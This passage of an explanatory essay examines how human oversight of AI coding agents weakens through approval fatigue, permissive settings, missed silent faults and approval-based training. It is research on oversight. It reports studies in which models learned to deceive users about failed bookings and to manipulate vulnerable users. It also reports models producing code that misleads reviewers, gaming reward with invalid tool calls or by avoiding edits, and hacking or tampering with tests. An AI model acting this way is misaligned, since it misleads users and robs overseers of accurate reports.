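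The human catch rate also fell within sessions. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. The human decline looks like fatigue, though growing trust could explain some of it, since 50 harmless prompts in a row are also a good record. A break halfway through might have helped separate fatigue from trust, since it should relieve tiredness without erasing the record.

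Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study compares people who saw it early with other people who saw it late. The late group may have been less careful from the start, because people who approve prompts quickly may also get through more of them and so be more likely to reach the fiftieth. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when each tester would see the command.

In any case, the decline accounts for little of the overall failure. Even early in a session, testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands. If they had kept up their early catch rate throughout, the overall rate would have been roughly 17% instead of 13.6%.

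The 13.6% catch rate may not hold for developers in general. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and the dangerous command never ran, because the test changed only the text of the prompt. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic also published the figures in a post defending its decision to make the automated reviewer the default. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to be chance, but Anthropic chose the setting and commands that produced it.

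Data from real use suggest the same. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. These users were doing their own work, but they also chose which mode to use, so those who chose manual approval may have had riskier projects.

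### Settings that stop the questions

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work, so they have not stopped exercising judgement altogether. A plan is one decision about something the user cares about, while a permission prompt interrupts work already under way and is usually about something harmless.

The 39% doesn't measure the share of bad plans that users catch, though. A user may reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong library, and nobody knows how many of the plans were bad.

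The clearest sign of change over time is in users' settings. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Anthropic says this share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 5% of users allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed the agent to run an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

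A careless approval by a tired developer applies to one command, but a rule that approves commands automatically stays in force after the developer has rested. A developer who writes such a rule at the end of a long afternoon has also decided not to check commands that the agent will propose in six months, possibly after a new model has replaced the old one.

The growth figure doesn't establish that the agent's good record led people to write the rules, because annoyance would also lead people to write them. And because people seldom delete a rule, the share of users who have one could keep rising even if their attitude to the agent had stopped changing.

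### Checking that misses the fault

A permission prompt takes a second to approve, so people sometimes approve one without thinking. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people who had more time and mostly did check.

They began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without much thought. Several described the kind of trust that the flight-simulator experiments suggest. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Some had deliberately decided that a task did not deserve much checking. Others noticed that they had not been checking carefully only when something went visibly wrong. One participant became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

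The main study had 36 participants, who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In the other four, the researchers had planted *seeded faults* to see whether people would catch them. Two of these tasks had an obvious fault that made the supplied tests fail, with a comment explaining the problem. The other two had a silent fault, and the supplied tests passed. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee correct code.

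Participants fixed the silent fault in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results (39%). After 34 of the 43 misses with valid ratings (79%), they still rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of these misses came from simply not bothering. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far the checking got in each task.

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
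| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed another two faults by other routes. The largest drop was between the first two rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the faulty version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Five times, participants misread evidence of the fault that was in front of them.

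Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Their confidence did not indicate whether they had caught the fault. How thoroughly they thought they had checked was a better indicator, at least when comparing tasks done by the same person.

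The study also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful. Overall it did not. Participants caught 39% of silent faults that came before the obvious failure in a round of three tasks and 40% of those that came after it. But the timing seemed to matter. They caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after an obvious failure, and only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. (These counts add up to 13 of 35, whereas 40% of 35 is 14, so there is a small discrepancy somewhere.)

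After an obvious failure and then a success, participants fell to 9%, far below the roughly 39% for those who had not yet seen an obvious failure in that round. If one success cancels the extra care that a failure prompts, the effect of a good record can return quickly, but that would not explain a fall below 39%. Perhaps fixing one obvious fault and then finding correct code convinced people that they had dealt with the problem. More likely, chance exaggerated the difference, because only six people were in the group with a task in between. The researchers reasonably call the result suggestive.

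People improved over the study, fixing 28% of silent faults in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. The researchers had shown them their results in between, and several said they became more careful after learning what they had missed. They aimed their checks better and understood the results better, but did not check more often. Practice may also have helped, but the improvement suggests that more experience with an agent doesn't have to make oversight worse. Outside an experiment, though, nobody would show them the silent faults they had missed.

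The 39% is specific to these tasks, on which catch rates ranged from 8% to 75%. One task in three contained a silent fault, presumably far more than in a developer's ordinary work, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that people would catch a smaller share of such faults if they were rarer. On the other hand, one participant admitted trying less hard because the tasks felt unimportant.

### Losing the skill to check

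Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants who rated themselves as beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent faults, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the direction is unsurprising. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference in how many faults participants fixed.

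Less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. An agent lets them produce code that they could not have written and may not be able to judge. If they accept it because the tests pass, they become responsible for more code that they don't fully understand.

This shows that checking needs skill, but it doesn't show that using an agent weakens that skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised that concern in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Automation turns people into supervisors while taking away the routine practice that would prepare them to step in. One interview participant said their coding skills were getting rusty because AI now generated everything, but one person's impression is weak evidence. A proper test would measure the same programmers' skills before and after a year of heavy delegation, and compare them with a group that kept writing its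 own code.

The flight-simulator experiments do not provide good evidence of skill loss. People did worse after highly automated systems broke down, but a few sessions are too short for much skill to fade, so they had more likely lost track of what the system was doing. Of the three causes, loss of skill has the weakest direct evidence. It might also be the hardest to reverse, because someone who has lost track of one task can catch up in minutes, while relearning how to read unfamiliar code takes much longer.

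### Is it reasonable to check less?

Checking everything an agent does would defeat the purpose of having one. The human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed fault does not prove complacency. People with several things to watch must sometimes look away from each of them, so they will occasionally miss a fault even if they divide their attention perfectly. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

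Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and finds half of all faults, and a missed fault takes 5 hours to fix. If 5% of the agent's tasks contain a fault, a check saves 7.5 minutes on average (0.05 × 0.5 × 300), well over the 2 minutes it takes. If the share falls to 0.5%, a check saves only 45 seconds on average. The break-even point is a fault in about 1.3% of tasks, so a developer who stops checking at 0.5% is behaving sensibly, even though they then catch no faults.

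The break-even point depends on the stakes. If a missed fault wastes 50 hours instead of 5, checking saves time overall whenever more than about 0.13% of tasks contain a fault, so the same developer should keep checking when the fault rate is 0.5%. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people respond to stakes, as the developers in Salerno and colleagues' study said they did.

Some of the decline in checking is probably reasonable, but people may still cut back too much or too little. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* takes up Moray and Inagaki's challenge by calculating the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task and comparing it with data from an earlier experiment. In the model, the best strategy is the same whatever the automation's reliability. People with constant, highly reliable automation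 monitored less efficiently than they could have, although they improved over time.

This supports the charge of complacency, but not very strongly. The claim that reliability should make no difference depends on the trade-offs assumed in the model. In the calculation above, where each check takes time away from other work, reliability makes a large difference. The improvement also suggests that some early misses came from people who had not yet learned how to divide their attention.

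The confidence ratings in Dissanayake and colleagues' study are harder to explain as a sensible decision to save effort. Someone who decides that a thorough check isn't worth the time should still recognize that the code may contain a fault. But most participants who missed a fault were confident that the code met every requirement. They underestimated the risk, so they could not have weighed it properly.

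Two assumptions in the calculation also tend to favour checking too little. The first is that the developer knows how often the agent's work contains a fault, when they can only estimate this from a record that omits faults that went unnoticed. The second is that the person who saves the 2 minutes is the one who loses the 5 hours. If the loss falls on a customer or another team, skipping the check can be rational for the developer even though it does more harm than good overall.

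People may also change how they supervise instead of supervising less. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users of Claude Code approve more of its actions automatically than new users do, but also interrupt it more often. This looks more like a shift from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in than like complacency. It may be a better use of attention if they are in fact watching. But longer runs without prompts also leave more occasions to interrupt, so the higher rate does not by itself mean closer supervision. Users also have no reason to interrupt when a fault produces no visible sign.

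## How careless approvals become training reward

If a developer approves an agent's change without reading it, the immediate risk is a fault in that developer's own project. The risk spreads to other people if the company that makes the agent trains on its users' approvals.

Suppose a busy developer approves a weakened test, as in the opening example. The coding tool logs an accepted change. The company rewards accepted changes in training, so the next update makes the model a little more likely to weaken tests. The developer has graded the model's work without looking at it, and probably without knowing that the approval would count as a grade. An *approval signal* is a user's acceptance, rejection, rating or follow-up that a company uses to train or select a model.

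The log records that the developer accepted the change, but not whether they read it. One careless approval among millions makes no difference. Carelessness becomes a problem if many users miss the same kind of shortcut, because that shortcut then regularly gets approvals it would not get from people who read the change.

### The loop that Mitchell and colleagues propose

Mitchell and colleagues describe this path as part of a feedback loop. Companies commonly train models on human feedback, and they often judge deployed agents by task completion, user disapproval and other user behaviour. A tired overseer might approve a plan because its explanation reads fluently, when an alert one might have studied it and withheld approval. If the company treats the tired approval as evidence of success, training can start to favour output that wins quick approval, such as confident summaries and oversimplified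 plans that are easy to skim. Such output makes careful oversight even harder.

This can happen without anyone wanting users to be tired. The company only has to measure approval when it wants correct work that someone has examined. The human rater then becomes, in their phrase, "the exploitable part of the reward channel".

The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues proposes this loop but does not measure it, and one step in the argument needs more support. The loop requires people to approve some kinds of bad work more readily than good work. If tired overseers approved everything, good and bad work would earn the same reward, and training would favour neither. The paper cites research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them, and real conversations that users rated favourably even as their beliefs or actions lost touch with reality. This evidence is about chatbots,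 and a developer deciding whether to allow a shell command may respond to different things.

The paper also suggests looking for the loop by tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue. A correlation would not show which caused the other, but the absence of one would be some evidence against the loop.

### When a lower catch rate makes shortcuts pay

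A toy calculation shows how tired overseers could reverse the direction of training. If honest work earns an average reward of 0.7, an uncaught shortcut earns 1 and a caught one earns −1, then shortcuts earn more than honest work on average when overseers catch fewer than 15% of them. The table applies the early and late catch rates of Anthropic's testers, about 17% and 5%, to shortcuts. It starts from 20 shortcuts per 1,000 attempts and uses the same simplified training rule as before.

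| Catch rate | Average reward for a shortcut | Average reward for honest work | Shortcuts per 1,000 after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0.66 | 0.70 | 13 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 131 |

With alert overseers, shortcuts slowly become rarer. With tired ones, they become more than six times as common.

The reward values are invented, and the catch rates come from a different task. The testers judged commands in permission prompts, not shortcuts in finished work, and their answers did not train anything. Fatigue also changes whether shortcuts raise the expected reward only when the threshold falls between the alert and tired catch rates. With a threshold of 30%, shortcuts would raise the expected reward even with alert overseers, and with a threshold of 2.5%, they would not raise it even with tired ones.

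A real training log would mix decisions by alert and tired overseers. At these rates, the average falls below 15% once tired overseers make more than a sixth of the decisions. The testers' overall rate was 13.6%, already below that threshold.

The calculation also assumes that honest work earns 0.7 no matter who is checking. This is reasonable if honest failures are obvious, as when an agent reports that it could not fix the bug. But suppose honest work fails 30% of the time, and those failures are as easy to miss as shortcuts and are penalized the same when caught. Tired overseers would then approve more of the honest failures too. Honest work would earn about 0.90 with alert overseers and 0.97 with tired ones, compared with 0.66 and 0.90 for shortcuts, so its lead would shrink from 0.24 to 0.07.

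*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about unreliable checkers in general. In its mathematical model, training improves a system as long as the checker accepts a larger share of correct solutions than of incorrect ones. Training stalls if the shares are equal and makes the system worse if the share of incorrect solutions accepted is larger. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial checking errors reproduced this boundary. So an overseer who approves 97% of good work and 95% of bad work still pushes training in the right direction, but very weakly.

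Carelessness alone should therefore slow learning rather than reverse it. Learning reverses only if bad work wins approval more often than honest work, for example because an honest agent admits that it failed while a dishonest one reports success.

### Early experiments

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) created this situation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A user asked a chatbot to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly if it mentioned the error. After training on these ratings, the chatbot often claimed the booking had gone through or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

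The "users" were language models following the researchers' instructions, so the experiment shows what training on such ratings can do, but not how often people would give them. The chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was a small model even then. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had already been through safety training.

In another setting, modelled on therapy, the researchers varied how many users would reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% would, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. Adding safety data to the training did little to prevent harmful behaviour, and using another model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

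The 2% result means that careful users may not protect careless ones. If a coding agent could tell which users skim its work, it could learn to take shortcuts only with them, and the average catch rate would hide the problem. Identifying these users would probably be harder than in the experiment, where the user's background implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. A coding agent would have to rely on signs such as terse replies or instant approvals.

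In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real people, but only to judge the results. In a pilot study, people checking a program wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for it. The researchers therefore trained a small coding model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval. Ten students with Python experience then had 10 minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

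The students wrongly approved 29.6% of faulty programs before the training and 47.9% afterwards. Their overall approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely changed. Carelessness does not explain this, because the students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The model's faulty programs had become harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote.

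Wen and colleagues also trained models to answer questions about long stories, and reported that people approved more wrong answers there too. That result has not held up well. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll on ICLR Blogposts, reports that the training code cut the stories so short that, in about 86–88% of examples, the model could not work out the answer. In those cases it could learn only to sound right. The reward model, which scored the answers, was never given the story.

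Chandna and co-authors fixed these problems and switched to a newer model in the one setting they reran. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. Wen and colleagues told them that the reward model's limited information was a deliberate and realistic design choice, but the original paper does not mention it.

The programming experiment has milder flaws. The code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and co-authors did not rerun this experiment or repeat the human study. I think the remaining evidence supports a narrower claim than the original title suggests, which is that training against a weak check can produce faults that people miss. The study does not establish that normal training on human feedback does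 so.

They also stress that paid annotators differ from users. They accept that training on users' feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products. The best-known case is OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### Hearts from real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later tested an approval signal on real users, the heart reactions that people can give to replies from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight predicted hearts had alongside helpfulness and safety. They assigned users to the versions at random.

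| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, compared with 4% for the version with the middle weight. Han and colleagues dealt with this mainly by keeping the weight low, although the use of "bye" nearly tripled even at a weight of 0.1.

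This is strong evidence that approval signals from real users can change a model's behaviour, including in ways nobody wanted. It is not evidence about careless approval, since users presumably meant the hearts they gave. But training reinforced a habit that merely tended to accompany approval, and it could also reinforce one that tends to accompany approval from people who approve without looking.

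### Cursor's live training

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains on its users' responses much faster. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is therefore positive if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

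With these reward values, we can calculate a threshold using fewer invented numbers. Suppose a suggestion has a 10% chance of being right and the user accepts every right one. If the user also accepts 5% of wrong ones, the overall chance of acceptance is 14.5%, and the model gets more reward on average by showing nothing. If the user accepts 20% of wrong ones, the chance rises to 28%, and the model gets more reward on average by showing the suggestion, even though it has a 90% chance of being wrong.

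*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar method for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Cursor turns users' responses to the current model into rewards, updates the weights and evaluates the new checkpoint. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint. Cursor can repeat this as often as every five hours so, unlike with most products, a user who skims Composer's work can change its weights by the next day, at least in principle.

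In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the response delay fell by 10.3%. Better code would produce the first two results, but so would better-hidden faults, because a user who misses a fault leaves the edit in place and does not complain.

Composer also learned two shortcuts. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. The second shortcut was to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since Composer got no penalty for code it had not written. Without a fix, its editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor's staff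 noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

Both cases show that training on live responses can expose gaps in a real product's reward. But the gaps were in Cursor's rules for scoring responses, not in its users' attention, so neither case shows an agent learning from careless approval.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to sustain. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas people trying to get work done are less forgiving, and each attempted cheat works like a bug report. This is a good argument about failures that users notice, such as an agent annoying them with needless questions. Even so, it was monitoring that revealed that the agent was avoiding edits, while the reward was still encouraging it to do so. The argument is weaker for silent faults, because Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting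 an edit, and a silent fault may take much longer to cause trouble.

### How much users push back

Other data support Cursor's view that users are not passive. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, found that users push back against the agent's output in nearly half of turns. This fits better with the high rejection rate for plans than with the 97% approval rate for permission prompts, and it suggests that the quality of an approval signal depends heavily on which response a company records.

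A company also does not have to count silence as approval. In *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), the Qwen developers used a model to label 535,737 rounds of interaction with coding agents. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of users' responses were neutral, 20.0% were negative and only 3.5% were positive. Satisfied users usually just move on to the next request. The training favoured behaviour that drew a positive response and discouraged behaviour that drew a negative one.

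Compared with ordinary training on the same data, this raised the success rate from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs that tests check automatically, and from 14.8% to 28.1% on a private benchmark. The users' complaints evidently contained information about whether the code was correct, so approval signals can improve a model as well as corrupt it.

The method still taught the model to imitate the neutral rounds, because they contain useful examples of coding. Those rounds would probably also contain any faults that users had failed to notice.

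None of these studies tested the link directly. To do that, researchers would have one group of overseers review an agent's work while fresh and another review it after hours of answering prompts. They would then train a copy of the model on each group's approvals and count the shortcuts each copy takes.

### When approvals do not reach training

Careless approvals don't become training reward if the reward comes from somewhere else. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026), the model's main reinforcement learning used simulated coding tasks and scored solution quality, with extra rewards for style and communication. Users who skim therefore have no direct influence on those scores.

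When rewards come from tests, they no longer depend on a careless user's approval, but models can still take shortcuts. The Qwen Team's models learned to hack the tests by looking up existing solutions and tampering with the tests themselves. On three variants of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that a model solved by hacking fell from 28.6% to 0.6% after the team began checking task quality and monitoring the agent's behaviour.

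Careless approval might still affect training reward indirectly. The Qwen Team builds training tasks from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed code changes, that a project's maintainers have reviewed and merged. If maintainers merge an agent's faulty change along with a test that expects the fault, later models could earn reward for reproducing it. The team found tests that required a typo in the output, and it filters out such tasks. It is unknown whether careless approval of agents' work causes many such tests.

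Feedback from models also avoids relying on tired users. Mitchell and colleagues see the shift toward it as a further concern because it gives people less opportunity to correct the system. But it weakens the link between careless approvals and training reward, unless the judging model itself learned from people's approvals. Meta's heart predictor, for example, sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals because users seldom reward a chatbot for refusing.

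Some companies also limit which users' data they can train on. Anthropic analyzed real Claude Code sessions only from accounts that had opted in to having their data used for training and analysis. Approvals from other accounts presumably never reach a training run. Even for accounts that opted in, the 97% approval rate matters here only if Anthropic uses approvals as reward, and its post does not suggest that it does.

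Approval still influences which model users get, though more weakly, if a company uses it only to choose between finished models. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the predicted number of hearts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users actually gave, and Han and colleagues recommend using the prediction to help decide which versions to release. Choosing the better-liked of two candidates every few months gives approval far fewer chances to shape the model than thousands of training updates would, so any drift should be much slower.

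## How undetected faults improve an AI system's record

An AI system's track record contains only the faults that somebody found. If one agent makes 40 mistakes and its overseers find 10, and another makes 10 and its overseers find them all, their records look the same. An unnoticed fault even improves the record, because the overseers count the task as a success.

An AI system's behaviour can influence the people who supervise it. In Bailey and Scerbo's flight simulations, people monitored a more reliable system less well. Overseers outside a laboratory can't observe reliability directly, so they judge it by the system's record of detected faults. That record improves when faults become rarer, but also when they become harder to spot or people stop looking for them.

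### Counting faults in 1,000 tasks

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks, of which 4% contain a fault. Overseers check a random half of the tasks, including 20 of the 40 faulty ones, and catch 80% of these, or 16. Some months later, the fault rate has doubled to 8%, but the overseers check only a tenth of the tasks. In another 1,000 tasks, they check 8 of the 80 faulty ones and catch about 6.

| Per 1,000 tasks | Faulty | Checked | Faults seen | Faults missed | Seen per 100 checks |
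|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40 | 500 | 16 | 24 | 3.2 |
| Later | 80 | 100 | 6.4 | 73.6 | 6.4 |

The number of faults has doubled and the number missed has tripled, but the number found has fallen by 60%. A manager who looks only at the monthly count of faults found would conclude that the agent is improving, and might cut the checking again. Dividing that count by the number of checks shows that the fault rate has risen from 3.2% to 6.4%.

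That works only if the overseers choose tasks at random. Suppose they check just the 100 most important tasks in the later period, and the agent gets 3% of those wrong and about 8.6% of the rest. The overall fault rate is still 8%, but they find only 2.4 faults per 100 checks on average, fewer than before. Salerno and colleagues' participants did look harder at important work, so this error is realistic. Checking whatever looks suspicious makes the agent seem worse than it is.

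Fewer checks also make the figure less precise. Even with random selection, 100 checks in the later period would find three or fewer faults about one time in nine, and the overseers would then see no increase.

In this example the visible count fell because overseers checked fewer tasks. Had they kept checking half, they would have seen 32 faults. But training can also improve the record by shifting the agent toward subtler faults, as in the earlier example of crude and subtle shortcuts. If the fault rate stays at 4% and overseers still check half the tasks, but now catch only 20% of the faults in the tasks they check, they see 4 faults instead of 16, and the rate per check falls from 3.2% to 0.8%. Dividing by the number of checks therefore corrects for skipped checks but not for faults that the checks miss.

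Mitchell and colleagues point out a similar ambiguity. If users disagree with an agent less often over time, the agent may have improved, or the users may have become more willing to go along with it.

### What a run of clean checks proves

If a share *p* of tasks contain a fault and checks never miss one, the chance that *n* random checks find nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. That value is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

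Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* later explained it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths. According to *The First Positive* (2022), the rule agrees with the exact bound to the nearest percentage point when *n* is above 30.

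| Clean random checks | Upper bound if checks catch every fault | Upper bound if checks catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 12% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Here *n* counts only the tasks that were checked. A team may remember 1,000 tasks without a problem, but if it checked only 50 of them, the bound is 6% at best, not 0.3%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see a claim that a treatment had no adverse effects to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

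In the earlier calculation, a developer who could check a task in 2 minutes, with a 50% chance of finding any fault, had reason to stop checking once fewer than about 1.3% of tasks contained a fault. To establish that the rate was this low only from checks that found no fault, the developer would need about 450 of them, which would take 15 hours. Most people will presumably stop on much weaker evidence.

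This is sometimes reasonable, because an overseer usually knows something before the first check. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) recommends using such knowledge, and warns that a cautious upper bound can backfire when it is used in a later decision. Suppose overseers found 4 faults in 100 checks of the previous release and none in 100 checks of the new one. Pooling the two gives an estimate of 2%, which is more useful for planning than an upper bound of 3%. But pooling assumes that the new release resembles the old one, which may be what the overseers are trying to find out.

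### Selective labels

Courts have a similar gap in their records. When a judge denies a defendant bail, researchers cannot see whether that defendant would have returned to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) studies how to evaluate a predictive program with such data. Judges choose whom to release, partly for reasons that the data may leave out, so the released defendants are not a random sample. A program that predicts well for them could predict badly for the defendants who were not released.

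An overseer chooses what to check, and each check reveals an outcome that would otherwise stay hidden. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) identifies the core difficulty as evaluating a decision system with data that the same system produced. A company deciding whether it can safely review less has this difficulty because its evidence comes from the reviews it already does.

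Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, *contraction*, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants a lenient judge released, because their outcomes are known. The program then detains those it rates riskiest until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and its results are compared with that judge's. A company could use the same idea to compare reviewers. If it assigns tasks without regard to difficulty and one reviewer checks nearly everything they are assigned, that reviewer's findings give a rough idea of what the others are missing.

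The comparison fails for any kind of task that nobody checks. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes that when human experts nearly all make the same decision, their agreement can be treated as information about the outcome if it stems from expertise. Reviewers of coding agents might agree only out of habit. If they all skip configuration files, they may know that the agent handles those well, or they may not have checked for months.

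The overseer has one advantage over the court, because the unchecked code still exists and a reviewer can go back and examine a random sample of it. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done on release.

### The hot stove effect in reverse

*On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* credits the idea to Mark Twain, who observed that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never again jump on a hot stove or a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed how ordinary learning produces this pattern. People who overrate an option keep trying it and discover their mistake, while those who underrate it stay away and don't find out they were wrong. Learning is therefore biased against options that at first look worse than they are.

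Overseers tend to overestimate a system's performance because good results lead them to check less. Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that when people take a smaller second sample after good first results, their overall average tends to be too high, whereas a larger second sample tends to make it too low. The overestimate can arise even if overseers never stop checking entirely.

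Suppose the true fault rate is 5% and many overseers, whose checks never miss a fault, each check 20 tasks. Those who find nothing check 5 more tasks, and the rest check 80 more. Each overseer then estimates the fault rate by dividing the faults found by the tasks checked. About 36% of the overseers find nothing in the first 20 tasks, and their final estimates average 1%. The others' estimates average 5.6%, so the average over all overseers is 3.9%. This is too low because overseers who find faults early check enough further tasks to bring their average estimate close to 5%, while those who find none check too few to correct their low estimates.

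More careful reasoning only partly removes the problem. Denrell shows that an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who gives less weight to small samples, makes no error on average. But when payoffs and prior beliefs follow normal distributions and good results make reasoners sample less, a slim majority end up with a more favourable view than the average they started from. In his two simulations of the original version, where good results make reasoners sample more, 53% and 58% ended up with a less favourable view, and reversing the sampling rule would mirror those figures.

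So people can overrate an agent without being lazy or engaging in wishful thinking, but this source of bias is modest by itself. It also fades as checks accumulate, provided the agent stays the same. If a developer replaces the model every few months, the bias may never have time to fade.

The original hot stove effect still applies to faults that people can't help noticing. Someone whose agent deletes a folder in the first week may stop using it and never learn that the next version is much better. The reversed effect requires that people keep using an option without seeing its results. Silent faults create this condition, which is absent from Denrell and March's account.

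Denrell and March found that slower adaptation reduces the bias but also means staying longer with poor options. For an overseer, the equivalent would be to relax oversight slowly after good results and accept the extra checks.

### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

A mistaken belief can also be stable. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium requires that all players do the best they can given their beliefs about the others, and that those beliefs are correct. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) weakens the second condition, requiring beliefs to be correct only about what actually happens during play. Players may be wrong about what would happen if somebody acted differently, and since nobody does, they never see evidence of the error.

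Suppose a developer believes that 0.5% of an agent's tasks contain a fault, when the true figure is 5%. With the costs in the earlier calculation, checking is worthwhile at 5% but not at 0.5%, so the developer doesn't check and gets no evidence that the estimate is wrong. About 90 checks, or three hours' work, would have a 90% chance of finding at least one fault, but the developer believes each check would take more time than it's worth.

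The concept explains why a bad situation might persist, but not how two parties drift into it, because players in equilibrium have stopped changing their behaviour. It is also a stretch to treat a model with fixed weights as a player that responds to its beliefs about the developer. The bandit problem, an analogy that Fudenberg and Levine draw themselves, may be a closer comparison. In it, one person chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, and it can be worth trying an option that looks slightly worse in order to learn about its payoff. Similarly, an overseer who expects to use the agent for another year has more reason to make a check that seems wasteful than one who is changing jobs soon.

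### Failed work that agents report as finished

Overseers who don't check a task usually still read the agent's account of it. If those accounts were accurate, the record could be fairly accurate even with very little checking.

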